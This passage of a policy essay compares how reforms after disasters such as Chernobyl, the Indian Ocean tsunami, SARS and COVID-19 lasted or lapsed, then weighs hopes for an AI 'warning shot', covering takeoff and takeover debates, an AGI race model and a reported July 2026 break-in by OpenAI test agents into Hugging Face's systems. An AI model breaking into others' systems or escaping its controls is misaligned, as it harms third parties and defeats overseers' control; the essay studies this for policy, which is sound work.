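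Reforms within Japan were much stronger. The old regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 parliament replaced it with an independent authority, which required plants to meet new standards before restarting. In 2024 the authority barred a reactor at Tsuruga from restarting because there might be an active fault beneath it. Fukushima therefore shows that a disaster can change the country where it happens without producing a treaty.

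### The Indian Ocean tsunami

On 26 December 2004 a magnitude 9.1 earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean that killed about 230,000 people in 14 countries. The tsunami took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, where some 35,000 people died without any official warning. Scientists in Hawaii had detected the earthquake within minutes, but their job was to warn Pacific countries, and they had no agreed contacts in most of the places at risk.

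After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, criticism of governments focused on the lack of warnings. Pacific countries had shared a warning system since 1965 under UNESCO's oceanographic commission. In June 2005 the commission set up a body to coordinate a similar system for the Indian Ocean, while centres in Hawaii and Japan provided temporary cover. Australia, India and Indonesia began issuing regional warnings in October 2011 and took full responsibility for them in 2013.

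The system first uses seismometers to detect an earthquake and computers to estimate its location and size and the waves it might cause. Tide gauges and seabed sensors then show whether a tsunami has formed. The regional centres send forecasts to national authorities, who decide whether to evacuate the coast.

The first large test came on 11 April 2012, when a magnitude 8.6 earthquake struck off Sumatra. The centres issued warnings within about ten minutes, and authorities from Indonesia to India moved people away from the coast. But the local response failed in Banda Aceh, the city that had suffered most in 2004, where some sirens sounded late and traffic jams blocked the roads out. The waves were small because the sea floor had moved mostly sideways. A large wave would have caught many of the city's people in their cars.

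Two disasters in Indonesia in 2018 showed other gaps. In September a tsunami reached the city of Palu within minutes of an earthquake, leaving almost no time for a warning to help. The earthquake, waves and landslides killed more than 4,000 people. In December part of a volcano collapsed into the Sunda Strait, causing waves that killed more than 400 people. They received no warning because the system was designed to detect earthquakes. Indonesia's disaster agency said that none of the country's detection buoys had worked since 2012 because of vandalism and a lack of money.

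Foreign donors helped to build the network, but each country now pays for its own instruments, warning centre and evacuation plans. A UN trust fund that Thailand started in 2005 with $10 million gives small grants to poorer countries. UNESCO pays for some of the coordination, but its budget is under pressure because the United States, which provides about 8 per cent of it, announced in 2025 that it would leave the organization at the end of 2026. The regional centres are fairly secure, since Australia, India and Indonesia need them for their own coasts. Sirens and buoys are easier to neglect because a village may go decades without needing them.

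### SARS in Taiwan and MERS in South Korea

SARS reached Taiwan in 2003. WHO's final count was 346 cases and 37 deaths, while Taiwan's own count is 73 deaths, including patients who also had other serious illnesses. The worst episode was at Taipei's Heping Hospital, where the authorities suddenly sealed about a thousand staff, patients and visitors inside. Infections spread within the building, and the health minister resigned. Because Taiwan was not a member of WHO, officials concluded they could not rely on outside help.

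Taiwan strengthened its existing disease control agency and infectious disease law. In 2004 it opened a national command centre, from which one official could direct several ministries during an epidemic, and amended the law to support this. It also designated hospitals to take infectious patients and stockpiled protective equipment.

Taiwan used these arrangements almost immediately in the next coronavirus outbreak. On 31 December 2019 health officers began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. The government activated the command centre on 20 January 2020, a day before confirming its first case, and soon took control of mask production and sales. COVID-19 killed seven people in Taiwan in 2020, out of a population of more than 23 million. The vice-president was Chen Chien-jen, an epidemiologist who had taken over as health minister during SARS.

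The reforms prepared Taiwan for some dangers better than others. Taiwan was slow to obtain vaccines, and when the virus spread in May 2021, only about 1 per cent of people had received a dose. More than 800 people died in that wave. The government disbanded the COVID-19 command structure in 2023, but the law allows it to set one up again.

South Korea learned its lesson later, from MERS. In May 2015 a man who had returned from the Middle East visited several hospitals before anyone diagnosed him. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38, and the authorities quarantined nearly 17,000. The public was angry mainly because the government refused for more than two weeks to name the hospitals where people were catching the virus. The president replaced the health minister that August.

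South Korea's parliament amended the infectious disease law in 2015, after the MERS outbreak that year. Officials now had to publish where infected people had been, and could obtain phone location and payment records to find out. The government also raised the rank of the disease agency's director and created a fast way to approve new tests in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four confirmed COVID-19 cases, health officials asked companies to develop tests. They approved one on 4 February, and by March laboratories were testing more than 10,000 people a day.

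The new openness harmed privacy, because some local authorities published movements in such detail that neighbours could identify the patients. The national human rights commission objected in March 2020, and the government then restricted what officials could publish.

Official death counts for 2020 make the reforms in Taiwan and South Korea look very effective, but two other countries complicate the comparison.

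| Place | Earlier coronavirus outbreak | COVID-19 deaths per million people in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS, 346 cases | 0.3 |
| New Zealand | SARS, 1 case | 5 |
| South Korea | MERS, 186 cases | 18 |
| Canada | SARS, 251 cases | About 400 |
| United States | SARS, 27 cases | More than 1,000 |

New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS but did well by closing its borders and locking down early. It is a remote island country, and Taiwan is also an island, so geography explains part of the success.

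Canada's experience suggests that a frightening outbreak is not enough to keep a country prepared. Canada had the worst SARS outbreak outside Asia, with more than 40 deaths, and created a national public health agency in 2004. The agency still existed in 2020, with a legal mandate, a budget and staff. But it had thrown away about two million expired masks in 2019 without replacing them. It had also restricted a respected system that scanned the world's news for outbreaks, and the system then issued no alert about Wuhan. Taiwan had stronger reasons to stay prepared, because it had constant travel to and from China and could not rely on WHO.

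### The 2014 Ebola epidemic

The West African Ebola epidemic killed over a hundred times as many people as SARS did in Taiwan, yet the reforms that followed it were less secure. Much of the blame fell on WHO, which did not declare an international emergency until August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. Expert commissions proposed many reforms. Some of the results lasted, such as CEPI and Africa CDC, but the White House biosecurity unit did not, and there was no new treaty.

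The World Bank's own reform was an insurance scheme, the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. In 2017 it sold bonds to investors under terms that would send some of their money to poor countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. The scheme was meant to deliver cash early, but the conditions were too strict for that. An Ebola epidemic in the Congo killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020, and the insurance paid nothing because it required at least 20 deaths in a second country. It paid out about $196 million for COVID-19 in April 2020, when the virus had already spread around the world. The money was shared among 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each. The World Bank closed the scheme the following year.

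## What separates lasting reforms from those that lapsed

The World Bank's pandemic insurance lasted four years, while the North Atlantic ice patrol has lasted more than a century. Both followed disasters that alarmed governments, so alarm alone cannot explain the difference. Two recent publications on AI policy list the conditions in which a crisis leads to reform. These conditions help explain why governments agreed on so little after COVID-19, but not why some of the reforms they did make soon lapsed.

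### Two lists of conditions

An essay in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. It concludes that a warning shot is more likely to produce an international agreement when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' political interests align, a solution is ready to use, and an established institution can bring governments together and draft a treaty.

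The ozone hole fits this list best. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, and industry lobbied against regulation for a decade. When scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN Environment Programme had already prepared a framework for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes, so it switched to supporting regulation. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, compared with 1990 levels. Vaccine manufacturers have no such clear reason to support the Pandemic Agreement, which would ask them to give away part of their output.

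*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), proposes four factors: how leaders frame the event, whether someone has authority that others accept, whether channels for acting together already exist, and whether the main actors' incentives align well enough to sustain the reform.

Their most successful case of reform followed the 2008 financial crisis. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, which gave governments similar reasons to act. They worked through existing central banks, finance ministries and the G20, and the stricter bank rules that followed are still in force. Their second case, the 2017 WannaCry attack, infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain strengthened its national cyber response, but little changed internationally because no institution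 had jurisdiction.

### The cases scored

The table merges the two lists. The scores are rough judgements.

| Disaster | Clear cause | Existing institution | Ready solution | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Accepted authority | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, 1912 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Lifeboat rules, ice patrol |
| Thalidomide (US law), 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Proof that drugs work |
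| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Industry inspections, no treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions |
| SARS in Taiwan, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | National command centre |
| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regional warning system |
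| Financial crisis, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stricter bank rules |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | New Japanese regulator, no treaty |
| West African Ebola, 2014 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | CEPI, Africa CDC |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Amended health regulations, some new agencies |

COVID-19 scores worst, which fits its modest international results. But anyone who scores these cases already knows how they ended, and some of the conditions are loose enough to fit any outcome. In April 1986 few people would have called Soviet and Western interests aligned. The main evidence that they were aligned is the agreement the two sides reached five months later.

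The two publications also disagree about whether COVID-19 met the condition of having an existing institution. The Option Space essay counts WHO as one but holds that having it was not enough, while Wilkinson and colleagues argue that WHO was too weak to count, partly because it could not enforce anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency could not force the Soviet Union to do anything either, yet both publications credit it with the success after Chernobyl.

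Later in their paper, Wilkinson and colleagues give a different set of four conditions, which leaves out the alignment of incentives and adds harm that affects all major powers equally. COVID-19 came closer to meeting the added condition than Chernobyl did, because Chernobyl's fallout mostly affected the Soviet Union and Europe.

There are also too few cases to test the lists of conditions. The Option Space essay has five yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 32 ways, but it examines only four events. The essay acknowledges that the conditions overlap and calls them a rough map, not a predictive model.

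Both lists mainly cover how governments agree on reforms, and give less attention to how they maintain them. Canada and Taiwan would score about the same for SARS, since each had a clear cause, a frightened public and a functioning health ministry. Both strengthened their defences within about a year, but only Taiwan maintained them until 2020.

### Blame, cost and exhaustion

The dispute over whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory damaged relations between countries. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China restricted imports of Australian barley and wine. The Option Space essay treats the dispute as a notable barrier to cooperation, but neither country blocked the Pandemic Agreement in 2025, and the negotiators are now stuck on samples and vaccines instead. Countries need disease surveillance and vaccines whichever account of the origin is right.

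Blame for the pandemic response did more harm in the United States, where it explains much of the state legislation limiting public health powers and some of the hostility to mRNA vaccines. But it does not explain why Congress left the $65 billion preparedness plan unfunded in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers and mostly supported the health agencies.

The burden of the remedies explains the backlash better than it explains the lapsed programmes. Shipowners paid for lifeboats and drug companies paid for trials, while lockdowns, closed schools and vaccine mandates burdened almost everyone. Standing preparedness is a much smaller burden. The $65 billion plan would have cost each American roughly $20 to $28 a year, and the national wastewater system costs each less than 40 cents. Wastewater monitoring requires nothing of the people it monitors, and it has faced proposed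 budget cuts but no popular movement against it. The mRNA programme also cost the public little, but many people associated the technology with compulsory vaccination.

A long crisis may also have left people too tired to think about the next one. *Public Health Policy as Public Choice Failure*, a legal article on the American response, argues that officials prioritized appeasing a pandemic-weary public over measures that would have served it better in the long run. Exhaustion probably affected when reforms happened, but Australia's experience suggests it did not prevent them. Melbourne spent more than 260 days under lockdown, yet Australia's parliament created a permanent disease agency in 2025.

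### Emergency money

Differences between American programmes fit the funding explanation well. HHS tried to take back emergency grants from the states in 2025, but Congress renewed funding for 2026 for CDC's older preparedness agreements with them, which are part of the regular budget. The contrast also holds between countries, since Australia gave its new agency permanent funding and the European Union made wastewater monitoring a legal duty.

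But money does not explain every loss. CDC lost more than a quarter of its staff while its budget stayed level, and HHS cancelled a bird flu contract it had already awarded to Moderna. In both cases the executive branch could undo the work without asking Congress.

### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect preparedness because voters give them no credit for it. The best-known evidence is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which found that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. The paper also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

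The study covered more than 3,000 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It combined election results, federal spending by programme, and estimates of the damage from floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural disasters. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris, while preparedness spending included flood defences, training and emergency planning. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, in 2008 dollars.

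The researchers then estimated this equation for each county and election:

vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share + error

The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national swings. The coefficient b therefore shows whether the president's party did better than expected where relief spending had been unusually high over the previous three years, and c shows the same for preparedness spending. The model uses the logarithm of one plus dollars spent per person, so that a few very large payments do not dominate the result.

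An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Voters rewarded relief only when the government paid it directly to individuals, not when the money went to clearing debris or repairing public property.

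To estimate the value of preparedness, Healy and Malhotra compared each county's damage with its preparedness spending in the previous two election cycles. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage. National damage averaged $47 billion over the three years before each election, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The increase would have cost $6.7 million, a saving of $7.37 per dollar spent in one cycle.

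Flood defences last longer than four years, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6 per cent depreciation and 4 per cent interest a year, which together shrink the benefit by about a third each cycle:

$7.37 ÷ 1.47 + $7.37 ÷ 1.47² + $7.37 ÷ 1.47³ + … ≈ $15

The study's margin of error for the 0.105 per cent allows anything from about $3 to $27 per dollar, though even $3 would justify spending more. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the researchers warn that the next project would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. The data cover natural disasters and not epidemics, so the $15 figure does not measure the return on pandemic preparedness.

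Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute this in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), arguing that election results show what voters reward, not what they want. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, majorities thought the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like COVID-19. Respondents also favoured hypothetical governors who had increased spending on prevention.

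These results are compatible with the earlier study if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. A survey that describes a governor's record gives people information most would lack at a real election. Gilens and colleagues also cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

The surveys support a prediction, made in a 2020 AI safety discussion, that most people would back preparedness if COVID-19 killed millions. However, Gilens and colleagues report that support was also strong before the pandemic, so COVID-19 may not have caused it. People seem to favour preparedness but not notice what politicians do about it.

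### Tabarrok's public choice account

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, extends this argument from voters to officials. Public choice theory assumes that people in government respond to incentives much like everyone else. In *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he summarises a paper that attributes the poor American response to short-sighted voters, bureaucratic gridlock and fear of blame. He does not assume that better leaders would have prevented the disaster.

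Dinerstein explains in *We Were Warned. We Still Failed* that fear of blame discourages officials from acting early, because the risk of acting is immediate and visible, while the harm from waiting comes later and is harder to trace to anyone. If early action does prevent an epidemic, people conclude that the danger was exaggerated and trust the next warning less, a problem known as the prophet's paradox.

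Tabarrok's best evidence is about who lobbies for money. Conversable Economist's *prepping for the next pandemic* (2025) contrasts the airlines with Operation Warp Speed, the government's vaccine programme. Airlines had spent more than $100 million on lobbying in the year before the pandemic and knew which members of Congress to approach. The government spent about $60 billion paying furloughed airline staff. Warp Speed was new and had no established supporters in Congress, so it had to take money from other programmes. The same difference in political support also helps to explain why preparedness fell out of the Build Back Better bill and why older grants that reach every state survived.

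The theory explains differences between countries less well, since Taiwan and Australia also have elections and cautious officials. Tabarrok is sceptical of reorganising agencies. He points out that Congress created the Department of Homeland Security to fix fragmentation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the 2009 influenza pandemic gave officials practice, yet neither produced a swift response in 2020. He prefers temporary partnerships with companies, such as Warp Speed. But Taiwan's reorganisation after SARS did work, and it follows from his own argument that once a temporary body closes, few people have a reason to defend what it built.

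His remedy for the funding problem is more persuasive. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *You can’t just say the word ‘government’ three times*, he argues that protection against rare disasters should not depend on yearly budgets. He proposes a trust fund holding $250 billion in government bonds, which at 3 per cent interest would provide $7.5 billion a year. That is within the range of annual spending under the $65 billion plan that Congress declined to fund. An administration would still have to be willing to spend the money.

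### The 2024 election

The simplest explanation for the American losses is that Donald Trump won the 2024 election. If about 115,000 of his voters in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin had chosen Kamala Harris instead, she would have become president. She would probably have kept the White House pandemic office staffed, the US in the WHO and Moderna's contract in place.

But many of the failures came before the election. State legislatures had restricted public health powers by 2022. Congress had rejected the long-term preparedness money and let parts of the preparedness act expire, the treaty negotiators had missed their first deadline, and USDA had waited most of 2024 to test the national milk supply. An American election also cannot explain why Britain did not commit to the independent preparedness body its inquiry recommended.

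The election was also partly connected to the pandemic, since opposition to COVID-19 vaccines and restrictions had greatly enlarged Kennedy's following. Durable institutions also have to survive hostile governments. The 1962 drug law and the nuclear industry's inspection body have outlasted many changes of president, partly because companies built their routines around them. The pandemic office was less than two years old when Trump returned, had few outside supporters and depended on the president to appoint its director. This left it vulnerable to any president who did not want it, though the election determined when it lost its staff.

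### Whether the lesson generalised

Reforms can last but protect against too narrow a range of dangers. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who has worked on catastrophic risks, has raised the worry that societies prepare for a repeat of the last disaster and not for others that might be worse. Britain's plans for influenza and Indonesia's earthquake-based tsunami warnings both fit that description. Healy and Malhotra note that the United States invested heavily in protecting passenger jets after September 2001, while its spending on preparing for natural disasters fell.

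People sometimes apply a disaster's lesson elsewhere. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina broke the levees in New Orleans, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Supporters cited Katrina on the ballot, and the measure won 67 per cent of the vote in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little directly. But Californians were applying a lesson about levees to other levees, which is a much smaller step than applying a lesson about a coronavirus to nuclear war.

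After COVID-19, the US Congress did take that longer step on paper. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, six days before the law that created the pandemic office. The act covers events that could seriously set back human civilisation, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and threats from new technologies. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess these risks, add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal disaster plans, and test the strategy in an exercise.

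The pandemic probably made legislators more receptive to the act, though its wide scope suggests that its supporters were worried about more than pandemics. The research organisation RAND published the first assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. It examined six hazards, including artificial intelligence. Congress gave the work to existing departments instead of creating an agency to reduce the risks. Portman retired from the Senate less than two weeks after the act became law. The next full assessment is not due until the 2030s.

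## What COVID-19 implies for hopes placed in an AI warning shot

Many people who worry about artificial intelligence hope that a limited AI disaster would lead governments to pass rules they had refused to consider. Since 2020 others have cited COVID-19 as a reason not to count on this. They argue that the pandemic was a clear warning, that governments mostly wasted it, and that AI will be harder to govern than disease. All three claims can be challenged, and in July 2026 AI systems caused an incident that began to test them.

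### Whether slow progress gives time to learn

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made an early version of the argument in 2020 about a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years rather than days. On one definition, world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. A slow takeoff sounds safer because people could learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree in time that the problem was serious.

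Krakovna thought governments had the same advantages with COVID-19 and made little use of them. They had dealt with SARS, but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's notice while the disease spread in China, yet most did not stock up on protective equipment. As late as March 2020, many people were comparing COVID-19 to flu. She saw no reason to expect a slow takeoff to go well unless institutions improved.

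Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the pandemic created problems nobody had faced before. A country short of masks, for example, would usually buy them from a country without an epidemic, but in 2020 there was no such country. He expected the causes of dangerous AI behaviour to change less as systems grew more powerful. A critic answered that the worst failures of early 2020 were at familiar tasks, such as promptly approving tests and imposing restrictions, and Shah conceded that this weakened his point.

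His other replies have held up better. Most governments took about two months to act, which was too slow for the virus but might be fast enough for a danger that builds over years. People can also choose not to release a dangerous AI system, whereas they can't choose whether a new virus appears. Researchers could therefore study the failures of weak systems and prevent worse ones.

That hope depends on being able to explain the failures. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. The supplement argues that when an AI system misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without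 finding out exactly what went wrong. If so, they may learn less from an accident than Shah hoped.

Another participant in the 2020 debate thought that AI, unlike a new virus, would be as visible as cars long before it became dangerous. Krakovna doubted that visibility would be enough, since the owner of a household robot might reason that it had never tried to take over the world. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* later objected that such comparisons were made in the middle of the crisis rather than at its end. By the end there was some evidence of learning, because governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. But several banned flights after the variant was already spreading at home, which did little good.

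### Whether governments wasted the warning

In 2022, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that if governments could not ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that killed millions, they would not stop AI companies with enormous commercial interests. In gain-of-function research, scientists make viruses more infectious or more lethal in order to study them. Few scientists do this work, most of them with public money, and no large industry depends on it. In early 2021, Soares had told colleagues to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, as practice for AI. He judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

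*Will there be warning shots?* adds that even a small chance that such research had killed millions was reason enough to ban it, though nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory. It says that the research continued largely unrestricted around the world as of August 2025, and that the dispute over the virus's origin may have made agreement harder.

Gain-of-function research is a narrow test of what governments learned. The wider record includes wastewater monitoring, new disease agencies and amended health regulations, so "approximately nothing" is too strong, though "much less than the damage justified" is fair. The verdict may also have come too early. By 2025 the United States was moving to stop funding the riskiest experiments, even though the same administration had emptied the White House pandemic office. A warning can take years to have an effect, and the people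 who act on it may not be those who raised the alarm.

Soares's critics listed threats that governments had taken seriously. American authorities reorganised airport security after September 2001 and spent heavily to fix the millennium computer bug before it did any harm. They also paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons in the 1990s, and they track asteroids. One of his defenders answered that Soares had never claimed governments always fail. The defender said that controlling advanced AI would be harder than any of those tasks, and that the pandemic was the best available test of whether concerned people could make a government perform far better than usual.

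Another reply was that COVID-19 is only one case. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that governments respond well to 70 per cent of warning shots or to 30 per cent. One failure should lower the probability they give the higher figure from 50 to 30 per cent. That is a substantial drop, but one success, such as the Montreal Protocol, would reverse it. The pandemic is therefore a reason to doubt that AI warning shots would work, but not to be certain that they would fail.

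The claim that AI is harder to govern should be assessed separately for public and corporate resistance. Rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, would apply mainly to a few companies, so a popular revolt like the one against public health powers seems less likely. But those companies are rich and well connected, so their resistance would look more like the airlines' successful lobbying for pandemic aid.

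Prepared people can also use a disaster for their own purposes. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the September 2001 attacks, then used those attacks to justify doing so, though Iraq had not carried them out. Similarly, if a terrorist made a biological weapon with an AI system's help, AI companies might argue for building a more powerful system to defend against the next one.

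### A race that fear does not slow

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason for pessimism that applies even if everyone is competent. He models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The payoffs are:

leader = (1 − S) × πV − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × πV − (1 − π) × D

Here V is the value of the technology, S is the loser's share of it, and I is the cost of deploying. π is the chance that deployment goes safely, and D is the damage each side suffers if it does not. Because a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, the term containing D is the same in both lines and cancels when a player compares them. Leading is therefore better than following when V exceeds I ÷ [(1 − 2S) × π].

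Suppose the winner takes everything, deploying costs 10, the chance of safety is 0.8 and a catastrophe would cost each side 100. The first row below shows the result, and each later row changes one number.

| Situation | Leading beats following when V exceeds | Deploying has a positive expected payoff when V exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Both sides expect twice the damage | 12.5 | 62.5 |
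| The leader alone would pay a further 50 if deployment went wrong | 25 | 50 |
| The loser receives a quarter of the value | 25 | 50 |
| Both sides halve their estimate of the chance of safety | 25 | 175 |

At the starting point, a rival whose technology is worth between 12.5 and 37.5 deploys it despite expecting to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a disaster made both sides fear twice the damage, the region would widen, but the point at which they deploy would stay the same. He concludes that a warning shot would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making the leader post a bond that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate, or by guaranteeing the loser a share.

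The result depends on assuming that waiting protects nobody, because the rival will deploy anyway and the harm will be the same. Tan acknowledges that in practice the two sides may not be equally exposed. He also cites a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which both sides can still decide whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected damage exceeds the advantage of being first, so a frightening accident could encourage restraint. The two models differ on whether the race has gone so far that each side assumes the other will go ahead.

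Tan treats a warning shot as information about D, but an accident may also provide information about π, the chance of safety. Developers who discover that their controls do not work should lower their estimate of π, which delays deployment under Tan's formula, as the last row shows. An accident can instead hasten deployment if each side thinks only its rival is careless. If a developer puts its own chance of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75, the point at which leading becomes attractive falls from 12.5 to 6.25, and greater fear of a catastrophe lowers it further.

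### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nobody died, but the break-in is a possible warning shot because it caused alarm, which grew over the following months as further incidents came to light.

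On 23 July, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause after another incident and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. That month it also asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

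The table lists the main responses, along with measures already under way that people might mistake for responses.

| Date | Measure | Binding or voluntary | Money | Caused by the incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | California and New York laws on frontier AI | Binding | Work falls to state agencies | No |
| June 2026 | President's order for government checks before release | Voluntary | No dedicated fund known | No |
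| July 2026 | House "kill switch" bill | Would be binding, but not law | None yet | Yes |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI's training pauses | Voluntary | The company bears the cost | Yes |
| Late September 2026 | US-China dialogue and alert channel | Voluntary | No dedicated fund known | Probably in part |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary | The companies pay | Probably |
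| Confirmed 30 September 2026 | Federal Trade Commission probe of AI companies | Binding legal powers, but no new rules | The agency's own budget | Apparently began earlier |
| 4 October 2026 | Federal "Super Intelligence Force" | Advisory | No dedicated fund known | Probably |

Every binding measure in the table either predates the July break-in or has not become law. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. An official confirmed the trade commission's investigation to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Even the FRONTIER Act, a leading House bill described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), dates from June. It would require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce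 secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The one-page accord is the federal government's main response. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to monitor their models, set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On the same day, he ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vice President JD Vance welcomed the administration's preference for working with the companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

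The agreement with China is more surprising, because governments rarely discuss the safety of a technology in which they are competing. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two sides would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to share methods for testing models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert channel requires little of either government, as does the 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents, but it lacks the convention's status as a treaty.

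### Where the alarm went

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. After the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Crowell & Moring cited an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

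But much of the concern was about other problems. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which house the computers AI runs on and use a lot of electricity and water. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for other electricity customers. People can see data centres from the road and notice their effect on their bills, but very few have watched an agent escape its controls.

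Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that leaders of both parties in the House supported using the annual defence bill to limit chip sales to China. The AI legislation with the best chance of passing before the new year therefore aimed to keep chips from China, and would do nothing to stop an American company's agents from breaking into other people's computers. Kingdon's account predicts something like this, since the chip bills were already written when the scandal drew attention to them.

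One researcher's resignation seems to have moved some senators more than the break-in did. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan safety bill largely because the researcher had left Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Meanwhile, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

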